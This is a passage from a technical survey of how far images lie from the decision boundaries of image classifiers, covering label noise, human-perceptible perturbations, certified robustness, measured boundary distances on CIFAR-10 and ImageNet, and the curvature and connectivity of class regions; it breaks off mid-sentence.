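If a dataset contains two identical images with different labels, the distance between their classes is zero. The dataset is then not r-separated for any positive r, and every classifier gets at least one of the two images wrong. Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2025), in *OCCAM*, looked for such pairs in samples from four datasets. They found none in CIFAR-10, three duplicates with different labels among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, and four among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For ImageNet, they report eight cases of label noise in 40,000 images.

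Ding and colleagues call the standard collections quite clean because these rates are at most one image in 5,000. However, their counts of duplicates are too low, because searching a sample finds a pair only if both copies are in it. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a random sample of 40,000 contains only about 16 per cent of the pairs. The full set may hold around six times as many pairs as the sample, which would still be few.

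*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier search for duplicates in ImageNet's training and validation images, which found that every copy within each group of identical images had a different label. This suggests that ImageNet's creators removed duplicates only within each class, wrongly assuming that identical images would have the same label. The review also covers near duplicates, such as several photographs from one photo shoot.

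Near duplicates can be far apart in pixel space. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in a collection of skin photographs, counts two pictures as near duplicates if they show the same lesion, even from different viewpoints. A change of viewpoint alters most pixels, so a search by pixel distance would miss many of these pairs. The benchmark therefore takes its candidate pairs from nearest neighbours in features learned by a network.

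Wrong labels are a separate problem. If a picture of a 5 is labeled 1, it may lie very near other 5s, which would make the measured distance between the two classes small even if no real 1 is near a real 5. Correcting the label removes the apparent closeness. Auditors often count only the most obvious errors; *CleanPatrick*, for example, treats a label as an error only when medical crowd workers judged it "clearly wrong".

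Some images have no available correction. *Flaws of ImageNet* compares several projects that relabelled ImageNet and sorts the images by the outcome. Some show one object, and the projects agree that the original label is right or agree on its replacement. Others show several objects and deserve several labels. For a third group the projects propose different corrections, and for a last one they do not agree on any label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a screen could correctly appear in three classes, so two almost identical frames of the same desk could have different labels, both correct. The measurements of separation treat each recorded label as the only correct one, so they do not distinguish such a pair from a labelling error.

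### Small changes that alter what people see

Benchmark datasets contain few images that lie between classes, because people seldom photograph anything that looks halfway between a dog and a frog. But researchers can construct such images and ask people what they see.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives pixel-space distances for photographs from Restricted ImageNet. The greatest possible L2 distance between two of these 224×224-pixel images is 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs was about 130. Random changes with an L2 length of up to 30 did not impair people's recognition of the objects, and most researchers had assumed that no other change of that size would either.

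To find more effective changes, the researchers started from a photograph and repeatedly moved its pixels in the direction that most increased a network's error on the correct category. They pulled the result back whenever the total change exceeded a set L2 budget. They used four versions of one network, ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

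The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second. They then chose among nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They had no time limit, and the buttons changed places on every trial. The researchers used simple trials with circles and triangles to measure how often each participant answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

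Changes found with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a budget of 30. At the same budget, changes found with the network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 led people to name a category other than the original in about 90 per cent of reports. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a second adversarially trained network to alter reports at the same rate.

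A second experiment suggests that the altered images had not merely become unrecognisable. The 90 per cent figure alone cannot rule that out, because a person guessing among nine buttons misses the original category 89 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers altered each photograph towards a chosen category, for instance from dog to crab. At a budget of 30, people named the chosen category in 60 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the chosen category, at the same budget, had no such effect. The method worked almost as well on photographs from the internet and social media, where people named the chosen category in 55 per cent of cases.

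A change with an L2 length of 30 is small compared with 130, but a person who sees both the original and the altered image can tell them apart. Spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates, the change amounts to about 0.077 in each, or 20 grey levels. By comparison, changing every coordinate by 8/255 at this image size gives an L2 length of 12.2. With the best guide, people already named the chosen category more than 10 per cent of the time once the L2 budget reached about 9.

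Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between human categories "wormholes". They leave open whether one exists near every image and whether every category can be reached from every other. Their results set a lower limit on people's sensitivity, because the guiding networks only approximate human vision and may not find the most effective changes. The nine-button choice is also a coarse measure, since participants could not answer that a picture showed parts of two animals or nothing in particular.

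Later studies use the same sensitivity for other purposes. *L-WISE* (2024) uses small changes to strengthen, rather than weaken, the correct category, to help people learn to classify difficult images. Such changes can sharpen existing features, but they can also add new ones. In one altered photograph, something like a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images on the boundaries between a network's categories to study how people differ in what they perceive.

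*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) concludes that networks are closer to human performance than their scores on the usual robustness tests suggest. In its human study, common attacks on CIFAR-10 images often misled people too. The original label then no longer fits the altered image, but the test still counts the network as wrong if it gives a different label. The paper contrasts this result with a 2018 experiment in which small adversarial changes generally did not make people less accurate if they had enough time. The two results concern different images and attacks, so neither shows how often an adversarial change of a given size alters the correct label.

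Robust networks have predicted human categories well in these experiments, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network does not necessarily categorize images as people do.

### Changes that alter the correct label but not the network's

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change alters an image's true class but not the network's label. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network is invariant to a change that should alter its label.

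A handwritten 4 with an open top becomes a 9 when someone closes the gap. If the gap is six pixels wide and the stroke two pixels thick, closing it changes 12 pixels from black to white. The L0 distance between the two images is then 12, whereas the closest MNIST test and training digits of different classes differ in 47 pixels. The L2 distance is √12 ≈ 3.46, somewhat more than the smallest measured distance of 2.78. The L-infinity distance is 1, which is the maximum possible and also more than the smallest measured distance.

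Suppose that a network labels the 4 correctly and that someone has proved its label stays the same within an L2 radius of 4. The altered digit lies inside this radius, so the proof, though valid, guarantees that the network mislabels it as a 4.

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by amounts within the range for which a network was proven robust, then asked people to label the results. For many of the altered digits, people named a different digit but the network kept its original label. The researchers also replaced the object in ImageNet photographs using changes of L2 length 19 and 22, both below the limit of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used.

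They argue that training a network to resist ordinary adversarial examples can make this opposite failure worse. A network can become robust by relying on features that predict the label in the collection and are hard to alter. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that uses only the colour of the ground will be accurate on that collection and very robust. If someone then replaces a cow with a camel and leaves the grass unchanged, the network will still label the image "cow". The usual tests would not reveal this fault, because they apply small changes on the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

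### Sampled images and possible images

Whether two benchmark images are close depends on the distance measure and the perturbation size. No CIFAR-10 test image is within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 of a training image from another class. If a change of that size alters the label a network assigns, the error must come from where the network's decision boundary lies, because the classes in the dataset do not overlap enough to explain it.

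How close possible images of different classes come depends on which images have a correct label. The stroke that turns the 4 into a 9 covers 12 pixels. Raising them together from black to white, one grey level at a time, gives 256 images, from a clear 4 to a clear 9. If each image has a correct label of either 4 or 9, two neighbouring images must have different correct labels, although they are only 1/255 apart in L-infinity and 0.014 in L2. Possible images of different classes would then come almost as close as any two different image files can.

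Most people would say instead that some of the images in the middle are neither clearly a 4 nor clearly a 9. The distance between the classes is then the width of this uncertain stretch, which depends on how much agreement we require. The stretch is wider if nine in ten people must give the same answer than if six in ten are enough.

This limits how much robustness it makes sense to demand. If what people see decides the correct label, a classifier that kept its label constant within an L2 distance of 30 around every photograph would mislabel many of the images that Gaziv and colleagues constructed. Requiring a constant label only within a radius far below the distances at which people change their answers avoids this problem, and a change of label within that radius is the network's error.

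## How far ordinary images lie from a network's boundary

For a network with ordinary training, most photographs lie much closer to the decision boundary than to photographs of other classes. Adversarial examples show this, because each one gives an upper bound on the distance from the original image to the boundary. Training on adversarial examples moves the boundary farther from the images, but changes of at most 8/255 per colour value still make the most robust network mislabel about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images.

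### Upper and lower bounds

A photograph is at most 0.4 from the boundary if the network gives a different label to some input 0.4 away, and at least 0.1 from it if a proof shows that the label stays constant within 0.1. A search that finds no differently labeled input gives no lower bound, because it may have missed one.

Searching for the nearest input with a different label measures an image's distance from the boundary better than searching for any such input within a fixed distance, as many methods do. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined seven methods that search for the nearest input and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. They plotted the share of test images that a network still labels correctly against the size of the allowed change. The curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls as the allowed change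 grows. It crosses 50 per cent at the median distance, if images mislabelled before any change count as distance zero. Further searching can lower the curve if it finds smaller distances, but cannot raise it.

Rounding can stop a search from finding a nearby boundary. Many searches follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training usually minimises. With two classes, this gradient is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by one minus the larger softmax value. At a score gap of 20, that factor is about 0.000000002 and can round to zero. The search then stalls, and the network looks robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten can cause this without moving the boundary. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by dividing the scores by the gap before computing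 the loss.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The nearest boundary point within one polytope of a ReLU network is easy to find, but the nearest point overall may lie in any of a huge number of polytopes. Each polytope corresponds to a pattern of on and off units, and a network with 200 hidden units has 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, conceivable patterns. Most of these never occur, but no known method quickly finds the polytope containing the nearest boundary point for every network.

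Proving that a boundary point 0.3 away is the nearest requires ruling out a closer boundary point in every polytope that comes within 0.3 of the image. In the MNIST networks that Hanin and Rolnick measured, the nearest polytope face was typically less than 0.01 away, so a ball of radius 0.3 can intersect a great many polytopes. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) describe the exact calculation as intractable in general and compute an upper bound on the distance instead.

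### DeepFool

DeepFool, a search that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, gives an upper bound on an image's distance from the boundary. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

Let c be the original class and k a rival, with scores s_c and s_k. Let w be the gradient of s_k minus the gradient of s_c. In the linear model, a change δ reduces the gap between the two classes by w·δ, which is at most the length of w times the length of δ. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore points along w:

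δ = (s_c − s_k) w / ‖w‖², with length (s_c − s_k) / ‖w‖.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula. DeepFool computes the step length for every rival class and takes the shortest step.

For example, take an image with two grey pixels, (0.6, 0.5), and scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck.

| Rival | Gap to cat | w | Length of w | Distance in the linear model |
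|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.40 |
| Truck | 4 | (−12, 5) | 13 | 0.31 |

Truck has the lowest score, but its boundary is nearer because the gap between its score and cat's closes faster. The step is 4/169 × (−12, 5) = (−0.284, 0.118), which gives the image (0.316, 0.618).

If the network were linear, cat and truck would now be tied, and a slight further push would change the label. In a real network, the gradients change along the way. Suppose the scores at the new image are 3.5 for cat and 3.0 for truck, and w now has length 10. DeepFool then takes another step, of length 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the label then changes, the two steps together are at most 0.36 long, so the original image is at most 0.36 from the boundary.

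A variant for L-infinity distance instead divides the gap by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. In the example, this gives 4/17 = 0.24 for truck and 2/7 = 0.29 for dog. Neither variant checks whether another path would have led to a closer point on the boundary.

### Certified radii from random noise

A lower bound on an image's distance from the boundary needs a proof. One way to prove it is to limit how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, as Leino and colleagues do in their network. Another is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier.

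The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. To label an image, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, asks the original classifier for a label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the original classifier gives this label with probability p > 0.5 under the noise, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within an L2 distance of

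R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula describes the worst case, a flat boundary. If the original classifier's boundary is a flat surface at distance R from the image, a noisy copy of the image falls on the image's side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. For a region of any other shape with the same p, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same out to at least distance R.

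The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network's boundary may still pass arbitrarily close to the image, provided that noisy copies rarely land on the other side. The guarantee is also statistical, because p must be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of 0.95, the largest possible with that many samples. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

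### Flip points of a small network

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed nearest flip points for a network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network has 12 hidden layers and uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Its inputs are 200 wavelet coefficients per image instead of pixels. These are the strengths of 200 light-and-dark patterns that add up to a blurred version of the image. The network labelled 84.05 per cent of the test images correctly.

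A search over only 200 coordinates is more likely to find the nearest boundary point. The researchers used several optimisation programs, which almost always found the same flip point. For fewer than 5 per cent of the images, one type of algorithm found a closer one. This agreement is good evidence, but not proof, that the points are the nearest. The distances are not directly comparable with those for networks that take pixels as input, because changes here can only combine the 200 patterns.

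For one image of a ship, the nearest flip point was 0.178 away in L2 distance. A standard search for adversarial examples, which minimises the loss for the label "plane" while keeping the change within 0.5, returned an image 0.494 away, nearly three times as far. Such a search doesn't stop at the boundary, because a longer step can make "plane" still more likely. The line from the ship to that image crossed the boundary long before 0.494, and its direction differed from that of the nearest flip point by only 12.7 degrees. When such a search is used to measure distance, it therefore helps to find the crossing point on the line as well.

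Another image was 2.14 from its nearest flip point, so a search limited to a distance of 0.5 could not find one. Distances varied so widely across the training set that no single limit would suit all the images.

The study also tested estimates based on the gradient at the image alone, which equal the length of a single DeepFool step. These estimates were too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor that reached 20 or more for images farther away. The score difference evidently shrank more slowly on the way to the boundary than the gradient at the image indicated.

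Following the gradient's direction until the label changed worked much better. The crossing point was on average 1.06 times as far away as the nearest flip point. But for 7 per cent of the images, the path left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary. The angle between the gradient's direction and the direction to the nearest flip point also tended to grow with distance.

The researchers drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship images in the test set, and sampled each line finely enough that the output could not change much between neighbouring points. 89 per cent of the lines stayed entirely inside the "ship" region, which is relevant to whether such regions are connected. An image of a ship can therefore lie very close to the boundary in one direction even though most of the lines from it to other ships never cross the boundary.

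### Measured distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recent studies of full-sized networks mostly report how many labels change within a given distance, which shows whether the median distance to the boundary is above or below that value.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited both the largest change to any coordinate and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 they allowed an L1 distance of 4 and a change of at most 8/255 per coordinate, which is enough to change about 128 of an image's 3,072 colour values by eight grey levels each. Within these limits, an attack made a standard network, WRN-28-10, mislabel 93 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly.

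The two limits together also bound the L2 distance. The sum of the squared changes is at most the largest change times the sum of the absolute changes, so the L2 distance is at most √(4 × 8/255) = 0.35. For ImageNet, the limits were an L1 distance of 20 and a change of 4/255 per coordinate, so the L2 distance is at most 0.56. An attack within these limits changed 85 per cent of the correct labels of a standard ResNet-50 and 67 per cent of those of ViT-B/16, a transformer. For both networks, the median L2 distance from a correctly classified image to the boundary is therefore below 0.56.

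Scionis and colleagues tested 30 adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training searches for adversarial examples against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels those examples correctly. The table combines results from the two studies.

| Networks | Median L-infinity distance | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard (WRN-28-10) | below 8/255 | below 0.36 |
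| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (20) | above 8/255 for 11 networks | above 0.5 for 17 networks |
| ImageNet, standard (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16) | below 4/255 | below 0.57 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (10) | above 4/255 for 4 networks | below 3.0 for all 10 |

The entries marked "below" are reliable because each is based on inputs that someone found. Entries marked "above" mean only that the best available searches found no such inputs within that distance for more than half of the test images.

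The standard networks' boundaries are far closer to the images than the separation between classes requires. In CIFAR-10, a boundary could separate the classes while staying 27 grey levels from every image in L-infinity, but the standard network's boundary is within eight grey levels of nearly all of them. In L2, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 2.84, about eight times the upper bound of 0.35 on the distance to the standard network's boundary.

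The contrast is larger for ImageNet, though the comparison is rougher. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart in L2, more than 200 times the 0.56 that was enough to change most labels. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, people began to name a chosen wrong category at a distance of about 9, or 16 times that 0.56. In L-infinity, the classes of Restricted ImageNet are at least 0.180 apart, compared with 0.016 for the attack. But some of ImageNet's 1,000 original classes are probably closer together than these nine broad ones.

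CIFAR-10 images also lie close to the boundary of a smaller standard network, which Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. The network labelled 74.5 per cent of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent under an attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, and to 1.3 per cent under an attack with an L2 limit of 0.51.

### The best robust accuracy

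Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly both before and after an attack of a given size. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best entries, the newest of which date from 2024.

| Test | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
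| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The network in the first row mislabels 6.4 per cent of the unaltered images. For another 18.3 per cent, AutoAttack finds an image within 8/255 of the original that the network labels differently.

Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. When Bunzel compared them with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity test and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best standard networks reach 99.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91 per cent on ImageNet.

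Stalder and colleagues came close to the CIFAR-10 record with much less training. Their method adds noise to each image, then repeatedly smooths it with an edge-preserving filter before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, the method reached 74.32 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and 73.00 per cent when the attack accounted for the randomness of the noise. They suspect that part of the gain at larger distances comes from the filter obstructing the attacker's gradients rather than from a more distant boundary.

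*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they re-tested 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. AutoAttack can also miss nearby boundaries. At an L2 distance of 3.0, one ImageNet network still labelled 20.3 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, but only 15.5 per cent under the combined searches of Scionis and colleagues.

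Robustness under one measure of distance carries over only partly to others. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first for L-infinity robustness had an accuracy of 66.7 per cent at an L-infinity distance of 8/255 and 62.7 per cent at an L2 distance of 0.5. At an L1 distance of 12, which allows large changes to a few pixels, its accuracy was 7.8 per cent.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in free text, without a fixed list of labels, but they have the same weakness: a small change to the image can ruin the answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that under an L-infinity attack of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5, an open model with no adversarial training, scored 3.1 and 1.0 on two image-captioning tests and zero on two question-answering tests. Versions with adversarial training did much better, and more of this training helped more.

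In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked a larger LLaVA-1.5 model and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with altered pictures from a question-answering test. Both models lost accuracy, but Llama 3.2 Vision, which was less accurate on the unaltered pictures, lost less, especially when the changes were larger. For these two models, accuracy on unaltered pictures was therefore a poor guide to robustness.

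These attacks show that general training on a vast number of images did not remove the weakness from these open models. They need the model's gradients, and therefore its weights, so they give no distances for the newest closed models.

### Random and chosen directions

Random noise of the same length as an adversarial change almost never alters the label. This follows from the large number of input dimensions if the boundary is flat.

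Suppose an image is at an L2 distance D from a flat boundary. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer. A step in a random direction is spread over all d dimensions, so a step of length 1 typically moves the image only about 1/√d towards or away from the boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and in the other half the step must be about √d times D to reach it. √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for images of 224×224 pixels.

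If a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.36 from a flat boundary, a typical random direction that leads towards the boundary crosses it at a distance of about 0.36 × 55 = 20. Moving the image that far changes a typical colour value by 0.36, or 92 grey levels, which would make the picture hard to recognise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 in each colour value has an L2 length of about 1.74, nearly five times the distance to the boundary, but it typically moves the image only about 0.03 perpendicular to the boundary. To cross the boundary, the noise would have to move the image more than eleven standard deviations in that direction, which in practice never happens.

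The same arithmetic applies to L-infinity. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, a step of 0.016 in every coordinate closed a score gap of 10 because every step had the sign that reduced the gap. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically changes by only 0.18, 55 times less.

Certified radii from randomised smoothing are short because they must hold even when an attacker puts the whole change into the worst direction. Noise with σ = 0.25 displaces a CIFAR-10 image by about 14 in L2, but if the network keeps its label for 90 per cent of the noisy copies, the certified radius is only 0.32.

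An attacker can find such a direction easily. Liu and colleagues point out that each step of a gradient-based attack is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For CIFAR-10, this space has at most ten dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional input space. The gradients can change from step to step, so a long search may use more directions in total.

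Real boundaries are curved, so the factor √d is only a guide, but experimental results are consistent with its main consequence. Mickisch and colleagues cite a 2018 study by He, Li and Song in which random changes rarely altered the labels of ordinary images. Such changes did remove the new label from most adversarial examples made with a single gradient step.

Adding noise to inputs may be a defence, since it could push an altered image back into the region of its correct label. When Stalder and colleagues did this with their smaller network, both in training and in use, accuracy rose from 1.3 to 49.6 per cent under the L2 attack and from 0.2 to 25.5 per cent under the L-infinity attack. An attack that averages its gradients over many draws of the noise reduced the L-infinity accuracy to 12.0 per cent.

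### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch and colleagues found that the decision boundary moves closer to the training images during training. They trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and, after every epoch (one pass through the training data), used DeepFool to measure the average boundary distance of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was still declining late in training, when accuracy had almost stopped improving. The pattern was the same in the L2 and L-infinity norms, and training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

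Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the falling distance and found evidence against both. Overfitting should lower test accuracy, but the distance was already falling while test accuracy improved. The networks might also have been too small to be both accurate and robust. To test this, the researchers trained networks of the same design but replaced half the images in every batch with adversarial examples. The average distance then stayed relatively high on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the final L2 distance was nearly twice as large as with standard training.

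Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they moved closer still during both kinds of training. This is likely because the loss penalises wrong classifications, so training moves the boundary towards the misclassified images until it passes them. An image that has just become correctly classified is then still very near the boundary. Such images account for part of the fall in the average distance, but the other correctly classified images also moved closer.

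All these distances are upper bounds from a single search method, DeepFool. When it failed on an image, the researchers added noise and tried again, which may have led to a more distant boundary point. The datasets are also simple, and the paper leaves its CIFAR-10 results to a future version.

Later work on CIFAR-10 shows that adversarial training does not always keep the boundary away from ordinary images. Fast versions create each adversarial example with very few gradient steps, often only one. They are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks but still resists the one used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one fast method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and the networks reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy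 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

Longer adversarial training can also improve accuracy if there is enough data. Stalder and colleagues trained one network for 400 epochs with a million synthetic images and another of the same design for 2,400 epochs with 20 million. The second network had higher robust accuracy (64.4 per cent against 61.6) and higher accuracy on unaltered images (90.1 per cent against 89.0).

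## The shape of the boundary and of the class regions

An image's boundary distance describes only the nearest point of the boundary. Two networks can have the same boundary distance at a photograph even if one boundary is flat there and the other sharply bent, or if one network's "cat" region is a single piece and the other's consists of thousands of fragments. In the networks that researchers have examined, the boundary near photographs is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and each class region appears to be one connected piece.

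### Curvature in many dimensions

A curve in the plane has one curvature at each point, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A surface has a separate curvature for each direction at each point. For example, a cylinder with a radius of 4 has a curvature of 1/4 around its circumference and 0 along its length. The curvature in a given direction is the curvature of the curve formed by cutting the surface with the plane that contains that direction and the perpendicular to the surface (*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, 2025).

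For CIFAR-10 images, the boundary has 3,071 dimensions. At each smooth point it has 3,071 mutually perpendicular principal directions, and the curvatures along them determine the curvature in every other direction.

These curvatures follow from the network's derivatives. Let F be the score of a rival class minus the score of the image's own class, so that F is zero on the boundary between them and positive on the rival's side. At a boundary point z, the curvature in direction v is

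κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For the cylinder, F = a² + b² − 16. On the surface its gradient has length 8 and its second derivative around the circumference is 2, which gives 2/8 = 1/4. With this choice of F, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image, as the cylinder's wall does around a point inside it. Negative curvature means that it bends away.

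For a 32×32 colour image, H has more than nine million entries, but computing the curvature along a direction v requires only the product Hv. This product is approximately the difference between the gradients at z + hv and at z, divided by the small step h. Averaging the curvature over random directions along the boundary estimates the mean of the principal curvatures.

ReLU networks complicate this calculation. Inside each polytope the scores are affine, so H is zero there and the boundary bends only where its flat pieces meet. For such a network, curvature is meaningful only as the average bending over a finite distance, and it can change with that distance.

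### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) took LeNet and NiN, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones predominated.

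The boundary curved in largely the same directions near different images. The researchers collected the directions in which it curved most at 100 training images and extracted 200 shared directions from them. Near images outside this sample, the boundary was also much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The leading directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as images.

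The networks were also most sensitive along these directions. Noise within the 200 shared directions changed LeNet's labels more often than equally strong noise in the remaining 2,872. For LeNet, the component of an adversarial change within the shared directions had 64 per cent of the change's full length. The figure was 25 per cent for random noise, about what would be expected by chance, and 10 per cent for the difference between two photographs. Moving from one photograph towards another therefore changes the input very little in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

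The negative average curvature means that the boundary tends to bend away from an ordinary image, while the rival region bulges towards it. An adversarial example just across the boundary lies inside this bulge, and from there the same surface has positive curvature. An earlier version of the paper, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), uses the sign of the curvature to detect adversarial examples. The sign was as expected for 93 to 97 per cent of the points tested on the two CIFAR-10 networks. (One table in that version reverses the two signs, but the text and the algorithm agree.) The method also recovered the original label for 92, 88 and 74 per cent of adversarial examples on three ImageNet networks. It detected adversarial examples less well when the changes to the images were larger, because these carry the image away from the part of the boundary that it crossed.

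The average curvature can be negative even if the boundary curves positively in some directions, and an attacker can exploit these directions. Suppose an image is 0.36 from the boundary, and the boundary curves towards it in one sideways direction with a radius of 2. Moving the image 1.14 in that direction takes it to the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the same movement would be parallel to it and never reach it.

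Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found that many images share directions along which the nearby decision boundary is positively curved. They proved that these shared directions make a universal perturbation possible, meaning one small change that alters the labels of most images. Flat boundaries also allow universal perturbations if the perpendiculars to the boundary near different images lie in a space of only m dimensions. The length the perturbation needs then grows with √m rather than with the square root of the number of coordinates. In deep networks, however, m is typically larger than the number of classes, so flatness alone does not explain how short the universal perturbations are.

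### Paths between images with the same label

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. Fawzi and colleagues searched for such paths in the decision regions of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. They first checked the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line left the region, they took its midpoint and, if necessary, moved it to the nearest input they could find with that label. They then repeated the procedure between this point and each of the two images. They checked each path by testing points along it, spaced at about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images.

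The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairs of a photograph and altered random noise. The network gave both inputs in each pair the same label. The search always found a path between them that kept this label, and the path was on average 0.01 per cent longer than the straight line. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so the extra length is about 0.013, which is what a single sideways detour of 0.9 at the midpoint would add.

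Such short detours are possible because the boundary is so near. A small change is usually enough to correct the label of a misclassified blend of two images, just as a small change is enough to give a photograph a wrong label.

The class regions are not convex, because a straight line between two points in the same region sometimes leaves it. A random blend of two images from the same region kept their label about 80 per cent of the time, but a blend of five or more usually did not. In the flip-point study, most but not all straight lines between images of ships stayed inside the "ship" region.

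### Filling loops

A connected region can have a hole, as a ring in the plane does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point inside it. Equivalently, every loop can be filled by a disc that lies inside the region and may be stretched or folded but not torn.

In three dimensions, a tunnel that runs right through a region stops a loop around it from shrinking to a point, but a bubble inside the region does not, because the loop can slide over it. In pixel space, an obstacle must similarly extend through all but two of the dimensions to stop a loop. The large number of dimensions does not rule out such obstacles, so whether every loop in a class region can shrink to a point has to be tested.

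Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether loops in decision regions can be filled. They took four images P, Q, R and T with the same label and joined them into a loop, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues for each side. Their first attempt at a filling was the surface of all blends

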